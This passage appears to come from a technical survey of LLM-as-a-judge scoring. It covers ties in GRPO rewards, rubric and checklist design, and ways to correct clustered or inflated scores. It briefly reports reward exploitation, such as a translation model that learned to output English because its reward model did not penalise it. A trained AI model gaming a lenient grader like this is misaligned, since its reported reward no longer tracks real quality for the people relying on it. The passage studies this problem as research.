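If all eight answers get an 8, the top and bottom of the formula are both zero. GRPO software normally sets every advantage to zero in this case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the scores give the model nothing to learn from. The model may still change slightly. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that GRPO usually includes a separate term that keeps the model close to a reference version, and that this term remains when the scores tie.

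The computing time spent on a tied group is largely wasted. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaces such groups with new prompts, but only after the model has generated all the answers, according to *Selective Rollout* (2026). Ranking the answers instead of scoring them doesn't help if the judge considers them equal. The ranking method in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), for example, gives every answer a reward of zero when they all tie. Rubric-based rewards can tie too, since different sets of satisfied criteria may add up to the same total (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026).

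Shifting every score by the same amount has no effect on GRPO as long as the scale has room for it. Adding one point to the first group gives 8, six 9s and 10, with the same advantages as before. Adding two points would give 9, six 10s and 11, but a ten-point scale caps the best answer at 10. The worst answer then has an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven have +0.38 each. Because the inflated scores cluster at the top of the scale, training no longer favours the best answer over the six ordinary ones.

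Compression alone does no harm here either. Scores of 7.6, six 8s and 8.4 have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the advantages are again −2, 0 and +2. But a judge restricted to whole numbers would round all eight scores to 8, which would remove the signal.

### When a tiny difference gets a large signal

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies meaningless differences. If seven answers score 8.0 and one scores 8.1, the last has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had scored 10. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an "illusory advantage". In image generation, reward models often give similar images almost identical scores, so the division trains the image generator to optimize for differences that may be noise.

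*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case in a system that recommends items to users. The reward for an item was the share of people who had named it. When only one list in a group contained an item that anyone had named, that list received the same advantage whether one person in 40 had named the item or all 40 had. One training run became unstable after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, trained normally, so instability can happen but doesn't always.

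A single unreliable score can do similar damage. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) notes that if a reward model wrongly gives a confusing answer an extreme score, that answer gets a disproportionate advantage. The extreme score also raises the standard deviation, which shrinks the differences among the remaining answers.

Noise can reverse the direction of training by giving a good answer a negative advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models each score as true quality plus a random error and finds that answers near the group average are the most likely to get the wrong sign. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, its model implies that in a group of eight, this happens about 14% of the time to an answer one standard deviation above average and about 30% of the time to an answer half a standard deviation above.

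One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this as the step that separates the Dr. GRPO variant from the original. The score of 8.1 among seven 8.0s would then have an advantage of only 0.09. But a judge with compressed scores would also produce weaker training.

### How much training loses

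Han and colleagues measured what happens when a judge gives nearly everything full marks. They trained one model to plan solutions to coding problems, while a second, fixed model wrote the code. Part of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests, and the rest was the plan's score multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate.

When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the plans as an LLM judge, it gave a perfect score to 573 of 600, or 95.5%. If the scores were independent, about 69% of groups of eight would have only perfect scores (0.955⁸ = 0.69). The real share could be higher, because the plans for an easy problem tend to all be good. The table shows the average success rate on four coding benchmarks.

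| Reward during training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.5% |
| Test results only | 52.3% |
| Test results and LLM judge | 51.5% |
| Test results and trained reward model | 54.9% |

Adding the judge's scores made the result slightly worse than using test results alone. Han and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in the scores. But the trained reward model had also learned from thousands of examples of flawed reasoning, so its advantage may come partly from better judgement rather than from fewer ties.

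*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in machine translation. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored translations one at a time, it gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of them, depending on the test set. When it saw the competing translations together, it gave the maximum score to between 22% and 40%.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to translate, with three reward models. One scored each translation separately in writing, one was a standard Bradley–Terry model, and one compared all the translations in a group. gpt-oss-120b scored the results out of 100.

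| Reward model | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Separate written scores | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Comparison within the group | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

Rewards from separate written scores rose almost to the maximum early in training and then levelled off. Translations into languages other than English collapsed because the model often wrote English instead, and the reward model didn't penalize this. Ties can't explain the whole result. The Bradley–Terry model gives continuous scores, which rarely tie, but it also led to English output and no improvement in those languages. And for translation into English, separate scores worked nearly as well as comparison.

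The English output is an example of a model exploiting a reward that is too high for one kind of answer. Zhou and colleagues warn that the language gaps they found could similarly lead models to switch to a language that graders score generously. They did not test this in training.

Too little variation slows training even when the grader ranks every answer correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a lower limit on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. If V is the average variance of the scores that a model's answers to the same prompt receive at the start, then:

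training time ≥ constant × V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum tenfold. They also prove that training can be slower with a reward model that has perfect pairwise accuracy than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The proofs assume a simplified form of training, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the link between variance and speed. In some experiments, training with a higher-variance reward model gave better results than training with the true reward. The researchers first put the reward models on a common scale, so the benefit did not come simply from larger numbers.

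*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports related evidence from tasks whose answers a program can check. Across checkpoints from two training methods, the share of problems on which every attempt failed had a correlation of −0.86 with relative test performance. A group of attempts that all fail gives no signal, just like a group of eight 8s. But a correlation can't show how much of the lower performance these groups caused, and the rewards did not come from a judge.

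The variance also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can separate one model's answers well but give another's almost identical scores. Checking a grader on a standard benchmark is therefore not enough, because the benchmark's answers may differ from one another much more than those of the model the grader will train. *SCOPE-RL* defines a more direct check, the share of prompts on which the model's own answers receive different scores.

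## Writing rubrics that give numbers a meaning

The prompt "Rate this answer from 1 to 10" doesn't define what a 7 means, so the grader's scores follow whatever convention the model has learned. A rubric in the prompt replaces that convention by specifying the quality to judge and describing what earns each score.

Suppose a chatbot has to explain why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. The Moon turns on its axis once per orbit, because the Earth's gravity slowed its rotation long ago. A common mistake is to say that the Moon doesn't rotate. Under the weak prompt, a fluent answer with this mistake might still get a 7. Rewriting the prompt step by step can make that less likely, though each step can fail in a different way.

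### Naming the quality and describing the levels

The smallest change is to name the quality, as in "Rate the accuracy of this explanation from 1 to 10". This should stop good style from making up for a factual error. The numbers still have no definition, so the next version describes them, on a shorter scale that needs fewer descriptions:

- 1: The explanation is wrong about the main point, for example because it says the Moon doesn't rotate.
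- 3: It says that the Moon turns once per orbit, but gives no cause or a wrong one.
- 5: It says that the Moon turns once per orbit and gives the correct cause.

Scores of 2 and 4 are for answers in between. The fluent but wrong answer should now get a 1, even from a model that normally gives 1s only to nonsense.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these two changes help. It used eight collections of texts that people had already rated, including summaries, stories and solutions to reasoning problems. One prompt asked for a score from 1 to 5 for overall quality, another named a criterion such as coherence, and a third also defined the criterion and described each score. The table shows how closely the scores from each prompt correlated with the human ratings.

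| Model | General quality | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.34, and the full rubric raised it only to 0.36. The descriptions barely helped GPT-4 Turbo, and Phi-3 did worse with them. They helped most with unusual criteria. The correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of creative stories, but from 0.369 to 0.376 on ordinary news summaries, presumably because the models could already recognize a fluent summary.

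A rubric also can't give a grader an ability it lacks. When the models scored solutions for logical correctness, only GPT-4 gave low scores to bad solutions. The others mostly gave high scores, even to wrong ones.

These results are good evidence that detailed descriptions add little to a grader's ranking of texts. Because correlations ignore the overall level of the scores, the results provide little evidence about calibration, which descriptions should improve most.

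Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompt described every score and added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure and more examples. Compared with a bare prompt, it cut the average size of the bias in toxicity ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Agreement with people on toxicity rose from 0.910 to 0.941, where 1 is perfect, but agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.96. Much of the improvement on toxicity came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which models given the bare prompt had apparently read 0 as "neutral".

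Describing every level may not be worth the effort. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that describing only scores 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five. Licht and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on political texts, using a scale of 1 to 9. Describing the scale points did not consistently work better than showing five scored examples chosen at random.

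### Reference answers and worked examples

A grader can't apply even a clear description of accuracy to an answer about why the Moon keeps one side towards the Earth if it lacks the correct explanation. Adding that explanation to the prompt as a reference answer lets the grader compare the two. Yamauchi and colleagues tested this on BiGGen Bench by removing the reference answer, the written criteria or both. The table shows each model's correlation with human scores.

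| In the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 |

Criteria and reference answers partly substitute for each other. Removing one of them lowered GPT-4o's correlation by 0.03 to 0.08, but removing both lowered it by 0.18. The correlation of Llama, the weaker grader, fell more in every case. Reasoning before scoring made up for some of the missing information. It raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.422 to 0.487 when the prompt had neither criteria nor a reference answer, but made no real difference when the prompt had both.

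The criteria helped more here than the full rubrics did in the study by Murugadoss and colleagues. One likely reason is that BiGGen Bench's criteria are written for each task and can mention the specific mistakes an answer might contain. Another is that removing the criteria also removed the name of the quality being graded, and that name accounted for most of the gain in the earlier study.

Repeating a request is a poor way to test whether a grader understands the scale. GPT-4o's scores were almost as consistent across attempts without criteria or a reference (0.896, where 1 is perfect agreement) as with both (0.908).

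Reference answers suit questions with one right answer. When the task is to write a poem or give advice, a grader may mark down a good response simply because it takes a different approach from the reference.

Worked examples are scored answers that show the grader where one level ends and the next begins, which is often hard to describe. For the Moon question, the prompt could include three answers, scored 1, 3 and 5, each with a sentence explaining its score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took their examples from sentences on which the human raters had largely agreed. A short prompt with three such examples and fuller instructions raised agreement on toxicity only from 0.910 to 0.916.

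Examples in a rubric can anchor the grader's scores, as with the scored reference answers that Li, Dou and colleagues tested. Including an example at each level at least gives the grader more than one number to follow.

### Adding up points

With described levels, a grader can still form an overall impression and then pick the level that matches it. To prevent this, additive scoring has the grader start from zero and add a point for each requirement the answer meets. For the Moon question, the prompt could assign one point for addressing the question, another for saying that the Moon rotates, a third for saying that it rotates once per orbit, and so on.

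The best-known additive prompt comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, by Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), who had a model score its own answers and then learn from the scores. The prompt gives a point for relevance, and further points for covering much of the question, answering its basics usefully, being well organised and showing expert knowledge. Llama 2 70B, after light training on 3,200 examples, agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs of answers when it graded with this prompt, and on 26.6% when it used an earlier prompt that described five levels of quality.

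Yuan and colleagues think the older prompt turned scoring into a multiple-choice question that the model couldn't easily break into parts. But the prompts also differed in wording, and the older descriptions overlap. An answer that reads like a blog post fits the descriptions of both a 1 and a 3. Random ordering would give about 50%, so the 26.6% probably also includes many ties that counted as failures. The result compares only two prompts on a model that is now very old, so it doesn't show that adding points is generally better. Many of the scores were still 4s, so adding points didn't prevent clustering.

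The method soon spread to filtering web text. To build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages for training language models, researchers had Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that an additive prompt worked best of the several formats they tried, and gives a reason similar to that of Yuan and colleagues. The researchers then trained a small model to imitate these scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb, about 15 trillion tokens. They kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which came to 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on this text got 37% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 33% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

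Llama's scores could serve this purpose even if they were inflated. The researchers chose the cut-off of 3 by trying several cut-offs and comparing the resulting models, so a 3 from Llama didn't have to mean what it would mean to a person.

The scores do seem to have been too high. For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had three people score each of 100 pages with the same additive criteria. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the pages. They took equal numbers at each of Llama's scores, so the rare high scores were over-represented, and some of those would be mistakes. They also favoured pages whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting.

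When a language model rewrote 100,000 pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their content, the FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The prompt's additive criteria had not stopped style from counting as educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still uses the prompt and changes it only by adding the language of the page.

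### Yes-or-no checklists

A checklist goes further and removes the scale. The grader answers yes or no to each question, and software calculates the score. sackfield recommends this for all evaluations, with weights for the more important questions and examples of what deserves a yes. For instance, the grader would say whether the code's intent is clear and whether it handles errors properly, instead of rating the code out of 10.

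Some checklists also include faults, which carry negative weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining both kinds of item:

score = (weights of merits present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula ignores the minus signs on the faults. Here it is applied to three answers to the Moon question:

| Item | Weight | Good answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
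|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon turns once per orbit | 5 | yes | no | no |
| The Earth's gravity slowed its rotation | 3 | yes | no | no |
| An orbit takes about 27 days | 2 | no | yes | no |
| Claims that the Moon doesn't rotate | −5 | no | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **0.87** | **0.13** | **0.33** |

The good answer gets (5 + 3 + 5) / 15 = 0.87. Anyone can see why it lost points, which is a big advantage over an unexplained 8 out of 10. But "I don't know" gets a third of the marks just for avoiding the fault. The more weight a checklist puts on faults, the higher the score for saying nothing, so a 0.5 on one checklist can mean something different from a 0.5 on another.

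A checklist can also miss overall quality. An answer may contain every fact on the list and still be confusing, or contradict itself in a way that no item covers. If items overlap, such as one for accuracy and another for absence of errors, an answer loses marks twice for a single mistake.

Yes-or-no questions don't always remove the model's own convention either. "Does the answer say that the Moon rotates?" leaves little room for one, but "Is this code well structured?" is a matter of degree, and a generous grader will say yes more readily. The search models that Yu, Li and colleagues tested overrated passages even when the only options were relevant and not relevant.

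### Telling the grader to be strict

A simpler response to high scores is to ask the grader to be harsher. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Overton describes a small test in which gpt-oss-120b scored four models' explanations of their sentiment judgements on 400 texts. It rated nine qualities, such as fluency and factual accuracy, on a five-point scale with a description for each level. The prompt already asked it to be "very critical", but the average ratings were about 4.5 out of 5. Overton then added three reminders to be a harsh critic, including "Act as an extremely harsh, but fair evaluator."

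Averaged over the nine qualities, the models' ratings fell by only 0.15 to 0.25 points. Relevance stayed at practically 5.00 throughout. Coherence changed the most:

| Model that wrote the explanations | Ordinary prompt | Harsh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 4.89 | 4.50 |
| Phi-4 | 4.87 | 4.41 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.84 | 4.31 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.86 | 3.63 |

The scores also spread out more, which Overton takes as a sign that the harsh grader was drawing finer distinctions. That may be right, since the first three models kept their order while the gaps between them grew. But the sharp drop for gpt-oss-120b, which was grading its own explanations, could equally be an overreaction. Without human scores for comparison, the test can't show whether the harsh ratings were more accurate.

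Lowering all scores won't fix compression. In the Brazilian exam essays that Sunkavalli studied, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points too high and the strongest fifth 216 points too low on the 1,000-point scale. Asking these judges to be stricter would help with the weak essays but make the scores for strong ones even less accurate.

More detailed instructions can also make a grader stricter. In another part of their study, Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten models 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and asked them to judge whether a chatbot's answers were right. With the bare prompt, 81.3% of the models' grading errors were wrong answers that they accepted. With the longest prompt, this fell to 52.4%, but accuracy stayed close to its average of 96.5%.

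At that accuracy, a model makes about 21 errors in 600. It would go from accepting roughly 17 wrong answers and rejecting 4 correct ones to accepting 11 and rejecting 10. The total is the same, but the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the share of accepted answers becomes almost exactly right. That helps someone who reports a pass rate, but not someone who needs each verdict to be correct. For most questions, the researchers treated agreement among the judges as the truth, so their figures leave out any mistakes that nearly all the judges shared.

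### Rubrics as rewards

In 2025, developers began to use rubrics widely as rewards for tasks that no program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to answer medical questions. A language model wrote a checklist of 7 to 20 items for each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. They tested the trained model on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses checklists written by doctors.

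| How GPT-4o-mini scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| From 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| From 1 to 10, with a checklist written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| From 1 to 10, with a checklist written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| From 1 to 10, with a checklist written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a checklist each added about eight points on their own, but together they added only 12 when the checklist drew on the reference. Yamauchi and colleagues found a similar overlap when they removed the two from a grader's prompt. A fixed checklist of general items, such as whether the response is concise, did poorly because it missed what each question required.

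HealthBench somewhat favours this method because it too marks answers against checklists. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a model could have learned what that judge scores highly. But in a parallel experiment on science questions, training with checklists improved results on a multiple-choice test by up to 7% (relative) over training with plain scores. The judge's scoring habits matter much less on a multiple-choice test, so part of the gain is likely real.

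The finer details of the checklists mattered less. Using only the essential items lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, but removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The full method, which scored 37.2% here, appears to be the same one that scored 35.9% in the main comparison, so differences of one or two points probably mean little.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to general instruction following. It uses checklists for 130,000 instructions and, where possible, checks items such as a word limit with small programs. Training on this feedback improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by a relative 5.4% to 6.9% on three benchmarks, while other kinds of AI feedback gave mixed results.

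Work in 2026 has concentrated on rubric quality. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) finds that automatically written rubrics often leave out important qualities, mix several into one item, or repeat themselves. Its method splits broad items into narrower ones, removes those that are redundant or favor worse answers, and gives less weight to items whose scores rise and fall together. Training Qwen3-4B with this method raised the reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubrics. The gains also carried over to two separate benchmarks, which matters because a rising reward doesn't prove that the answers improved. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) cites another approach, a system called DR Tulu that adds newly discovered information to its rubrics during training.

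*Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 402 prompts, each with about seven expert-written yes-or-no items. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. Of 81 answers to prompts outside the training set, the number that met every item rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter, so the model was not meeting more items simply by writing more. A check with a different judge also showed a gain but was inconclusive.

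Checking with a second judge is important because a rubric doesn't make judges interchangeable. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that the choice of judge affects the trained model even when the rubric stays the same.

### Yes-or-no questions or a graded score

Published advice conflicts on which kind of score to use. sackfield has not yet found a task that can't be split into yes-or-no questions, whereas Overton keeps a five-level scale with each level described and makes the grader harsher. Yamauchi and colleagues favour a graded score with clear criteria and a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend short prompts and combining two or three models. Short prompts suit their sentiment task, where added detail made no difference, better than their toxicity task, where it helped.

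Gunjal and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same checklists. In one version, GPT-4o-mini answered each item separately and software added up the weights. In the other, it read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score produced better models overall, perhaps because the judge could account for things the fixed weights handled badly. The sum is easier to inspect, and the researchers leave the choice to the user.

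A sensible prompt for the Moon question could use yes-or-no items to check the facts, where there is little room for a convention, and a separate score with described ends to rate how clearly the answer explains them. This separation would also prevent a fluent style from hiding the claim that the Moon doesn't rotate.

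## Correcting scores with probabilities, comparisons and human labels

A team can also leave the prompt alone and correct the scores afterwards. Some corrections use only the grader's probabilities, while others need a second model, many extra comparisons or a set of human scores. Corrections that rely on the grader alone can break ties and spread out clustered scores, but a team can't use them to tell whether the scores are too high, because nothing in the grader's output shows what people would have given.

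### Averaging over the score probabilities

The cheapest correction is to use the probability-weighted average instead of the printed score:

score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s)

Dividing by the total probability of the scores leaves out any probability the model gave to other tokens. Suppose a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.1, 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.2. The weighted average is 0.7 + 5.6 + 1.8 = 8.1. A second answer with probabilities of 0.2 on 7, 0.7 on 8 and 0.1 on 9 would get 7.9. The judge would print an 8 for both answers, but the weighted average ranks the first one higher.

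Wang and colleagues compared printed scores with weighted averages for four models on two sets of human preferences, and the weighted average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time without reasoning, averaging raised its pairwise accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84.0% to 88.0%. Nearly all of this gain came from the 17% of pairs on which the printed scores tied. Each tie earned half a point, while the weighted averages were higher for the better answer in 72% of these pairs, which adds about 3.7 percentage points. Lengthening the scale from 9 points to 99 didn't reduce ties in GPT-4o's printed scores, which rose to 20% of the pairs.

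Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, helps less when a model is very confident. If the model puts 99% of the probability on 8 and 1% on 9, the average is 8.01, which is practically the printed score. Reasoning before scoring makes a model more confident, and it cut GPT-4o's gain on RewardBench from 4.0 points to 2.3.

Larger models can have the same problem. When Licht and colleagues had two Llama models rate the fear of immigration in survey answers, both gave many 6s, but Llama 3.3 70B was much more confident in its scores than Llama 3.1 8B, so averaging smoothed them less. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the larger model's weighted scores for campaign advertisements still bunched around 0, 0.9 and 1. In *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini scored companies' climate disclosures from 1 to 5, and most of the weighted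 averages were close to a whole number.

Averaging also requires access to the probabilities, which many closed models restrict or withhold. Where they are available, averaging breaks ties with little extra computation and sometimes improves the ranking. It does little to correct the level or slope of the scores. If people would give an answer a 6 and averaging changes the grader's score from 8 to 8.1, the score is still about two points too high.

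### Removing a preference for certain numbers

If a model favours some numbers whatever the text, it may be possible to measure that preference and remove it. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn try this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, in four steps:

1. They ask the model for a random whole number between the lowest and highest score, using ten versions of the request. In one variant, the instructions for the grading task come first.
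2. They average the probabilities that the model gives to each number y. The result is P_random(y).
3. They compare this with the uniform distribution U(y), in which every number is equally likely. The correction is B(y) = log U(y) − log P_random(y), which is negative for favoured numbers and positive for neglected ones.
4. When the model grades a text, they add λ × B(y) to the logit of each score, the raw value that the software converts into a probability. They then take the weighted average of the new probabilities.

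Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 picks 4 in 40% of trials and 3 in only 10%. A uniform choice would give each number 20%. With λ = 1, the correction halves the weight of a 4 and doubles the weight of a 3. If the model grades an answer with probabilities of 0.6 on 4 and 0.4 on 3, the corrected probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the score falls from 3.6 to 3.27.

The researchers chose the strength λ using between 208 and 1,500 items that people had already scored. The method therefore still needs human labels, but only to set this one number.

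They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four tasks. The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores for the variant that includes the task instructions. The blank-text method gives the judge an empty input such as "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as the judge's bias.

| Task | No correction | Blank text | Distribution calibration | Random numbers |
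|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of news summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.617 |

The random-number method did best on summaries and sentence similarity, but the blank-text method did better on the other two tasks. The large average gain on similarity came mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which was hardly doing the task at 0.075 and rose to 0.470. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average.

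The correction failed on chatbot answers. People gave many of these answers the top score of 4, while four of the five models mostly gave a 3. The models did not pick 3 especially often when choosing numbers at random, so the correction made that score even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. It also seems that the number a model picks most often at random need not be the score it gives most often.

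The preferences also varied between models. Llama and Prometheus, a model trained for grading, favoured the highest numbers, Gemma favoured both ends of the scale, and Qwen and Mistral often favoured 1. Adding the task instructions changed these patterns considerably, so a correction measured for one model, task and scale may be wrong for another. Even an accurate correction removes only the error that doesn't depend on the text. It can reduce clustering and raise or lower scores overall, but it can't make a model detect a flaw it missed.

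### Matching the human distribution

Distribution calibration uses more outside information, namely how often people give each score. Sato and colleagues generated several scores for each item and averaged them with these weights:

weight of score y = q(y) / p(y)

Here p(y) is how often the model gives the score y across the dataset, and q(y) is how often people do, estimated by fitting a smooth curve to human scores. If a model gives 8s three times as often as people do, each 8 gets a weight of 1/3. If it gives 6s half as often as people do, each 6 gets a weight of 2. An item with eight 8s and two 6s then averages 6.8 instead of 7.6. The method helps least when the model's scores are most clustered, because an item with ten 8s still averages 8.

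For English-to-German translations, calibration made scores pile up less for all four models, but its effect on their correlation with human scores was mixed. Llama 3's correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.380, while Mistral's fell from 0.198 to 0.147. On English grammar corrections, Llama 3's fell from 0.180 to 0.021. In Asato and colleagues' tests, distribution calibration slightly lowered the average rank correlation on every task but reduced the squared error on three of the four. Distribution calibration can bring the level and spread of scores closer to those of human scores without ranking the items correctly.

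Sato and colleagues had more success changing the scale in the prompt. For the grammar corrections, Mistral's correlation was 0.25 with a scale of 0 to 9 and 0.33 with scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100. They call changing the scale a heuristic because the best scale differed between models and tasks.

### Subtracting a smaller model's habits

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses a second model instead of human scores to estimate the preference for certain numbers. Models from the same family often favour the same score. On a scale of 2 to 6, for example, the Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both gave mostly 4s. The smaller model is a poor judge, so much of what it outputs is habit, and subtracting it should leave more of the larger model's judgement:

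adjusted value = log P_main(y) − λ × log P_assistant(y)

Fujinuma tested this on the coherence of news summaries, using four five-level scales. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings for two models, each with and without a smaller assistant.

| Scale | Qwen2.5 14B | With 3B assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | With 1B assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.452 | 0.458 | 0.384 | 0.363 |
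| 1 to 5 | 0.468 | 0.470 | 0.309 | 0.390 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.313 | 0.426 | 0.257 | 0.337 |
| 3 to 7 | 0.336 | 0.398 | 0.426 | 0.408 |
| Average | 0.392 | 0.438 | 0.344 | 0.375 |

Contrastive decoding helped most where a model had done badly, but it barely raised the best result. Uncorrected, Qwen reached 0.468 on the 1 to 5 scale, and Llama's uncorrected 0.426 on the 3 to 7 scale beat all of its corrected results. Fujinuma used 10% of the articles and their human ratings to tune the method. A team with such ratings could instead use them to pick the best scale and do about as well on this task, so contrastive decoding makes more sense when the team can't choose the scale.

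It also requires running two models, although some systems already run a small one alongside the large one to generate text faster. The method works less well if the assistant is too strong. Replacing the 3B assistant with a 7B one lowered Qwen 14B's correlation on the 1 to 5 scale from 0.470 to 0.282, because the 7B assistant's probabilities reflected good judgement as well as habit. Like the random-number correction, this method can reduce clustering and improve the order of the scores, but it has no reference for how high they should be.

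### Comparisons instead of scores

Comparing items in pairs avoids favoured numbers. Researchers turn the verdicts into scores by fitting the Bradley–Terry model. An item that beats strong opponents gets a higher score than one that wins equally often against weak ones.

Licht and colleagues tested this on three sets of political texts that people had already compared in pairs: 334 survey answers about immigration, 935 campaign advertisements, and 3,499 statements from US House committee hearings, which were compared for grandstanding. They used scores fitted to the human comparisons as the reference.

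The models' comparisons gave better measurements than their printed direct scores, but weighting the direct scores by probability mostly removed this advantage. The table shows the rank correlation for each method, with the typical error on a scale of 0 to 1 in brackets. Both Qwen prompts contained five worked examples.

| Method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertisements | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
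| Qwen2.5 72B, comparisons | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, weighted direct scores | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on 1,000 pairs | 0.83 (0.23) | 0.88 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.21) |

Weighted direct scores ordered the texts better than comparisons did on all three tasks. Comparisons had smaller errors on two of them, so they may still be preferable when the distances between texts matter.

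The researchers trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model, on human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. With a thousand pairs, it came close to the prompted model on two tasks and exceeded its rank correlation on the third. Once trained, such a model scores each text directly, without further comparisons. It can also correct the ranking in ways that adjusting finished scores can't, because it learns from people which features of a text matter.

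Comparing statements takes many more requests than scoring them directly. The 3,499 statements could form about 6.1 million pairs, of which the dataset includes 38,348. Showing the model each of these in both orders would take 76,696 requests. That is about 22 requests per statement, compared with one for a direct score. Adding pairs may bring little benefit, since accuracy hardly changed when Licht and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons on the immigration answers.

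Chuang and colleagues used a simpler method, comparing each company's climate disclosure with 24 others and recording its win rate. This spread the scores out far more than direct scoring did. But a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since at the best single cut-off the two methods separated companies on a recognised list of climate leaders from the rest about equally well.

Comparison scores are also relative. If every company wrote a better report next year, the median win rate would still be 50%. The overall level of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary too. Comparisons can therefore break ties and correct the order and spacing of scores, but setting the level requires something else, such as including some items with trusted scores.

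### Mapping scores to human labels

The average level of a grader's scores is easiest to correct with human labels, which are scores that people give to a sample of the same items. The simplest method is an offset, which subtracts the grader's average error from all of its scores and so corrects only their average level. Each grader needs its own offset, and perhaps a separate one for each language, as in the correction by Zhou and colleagues.

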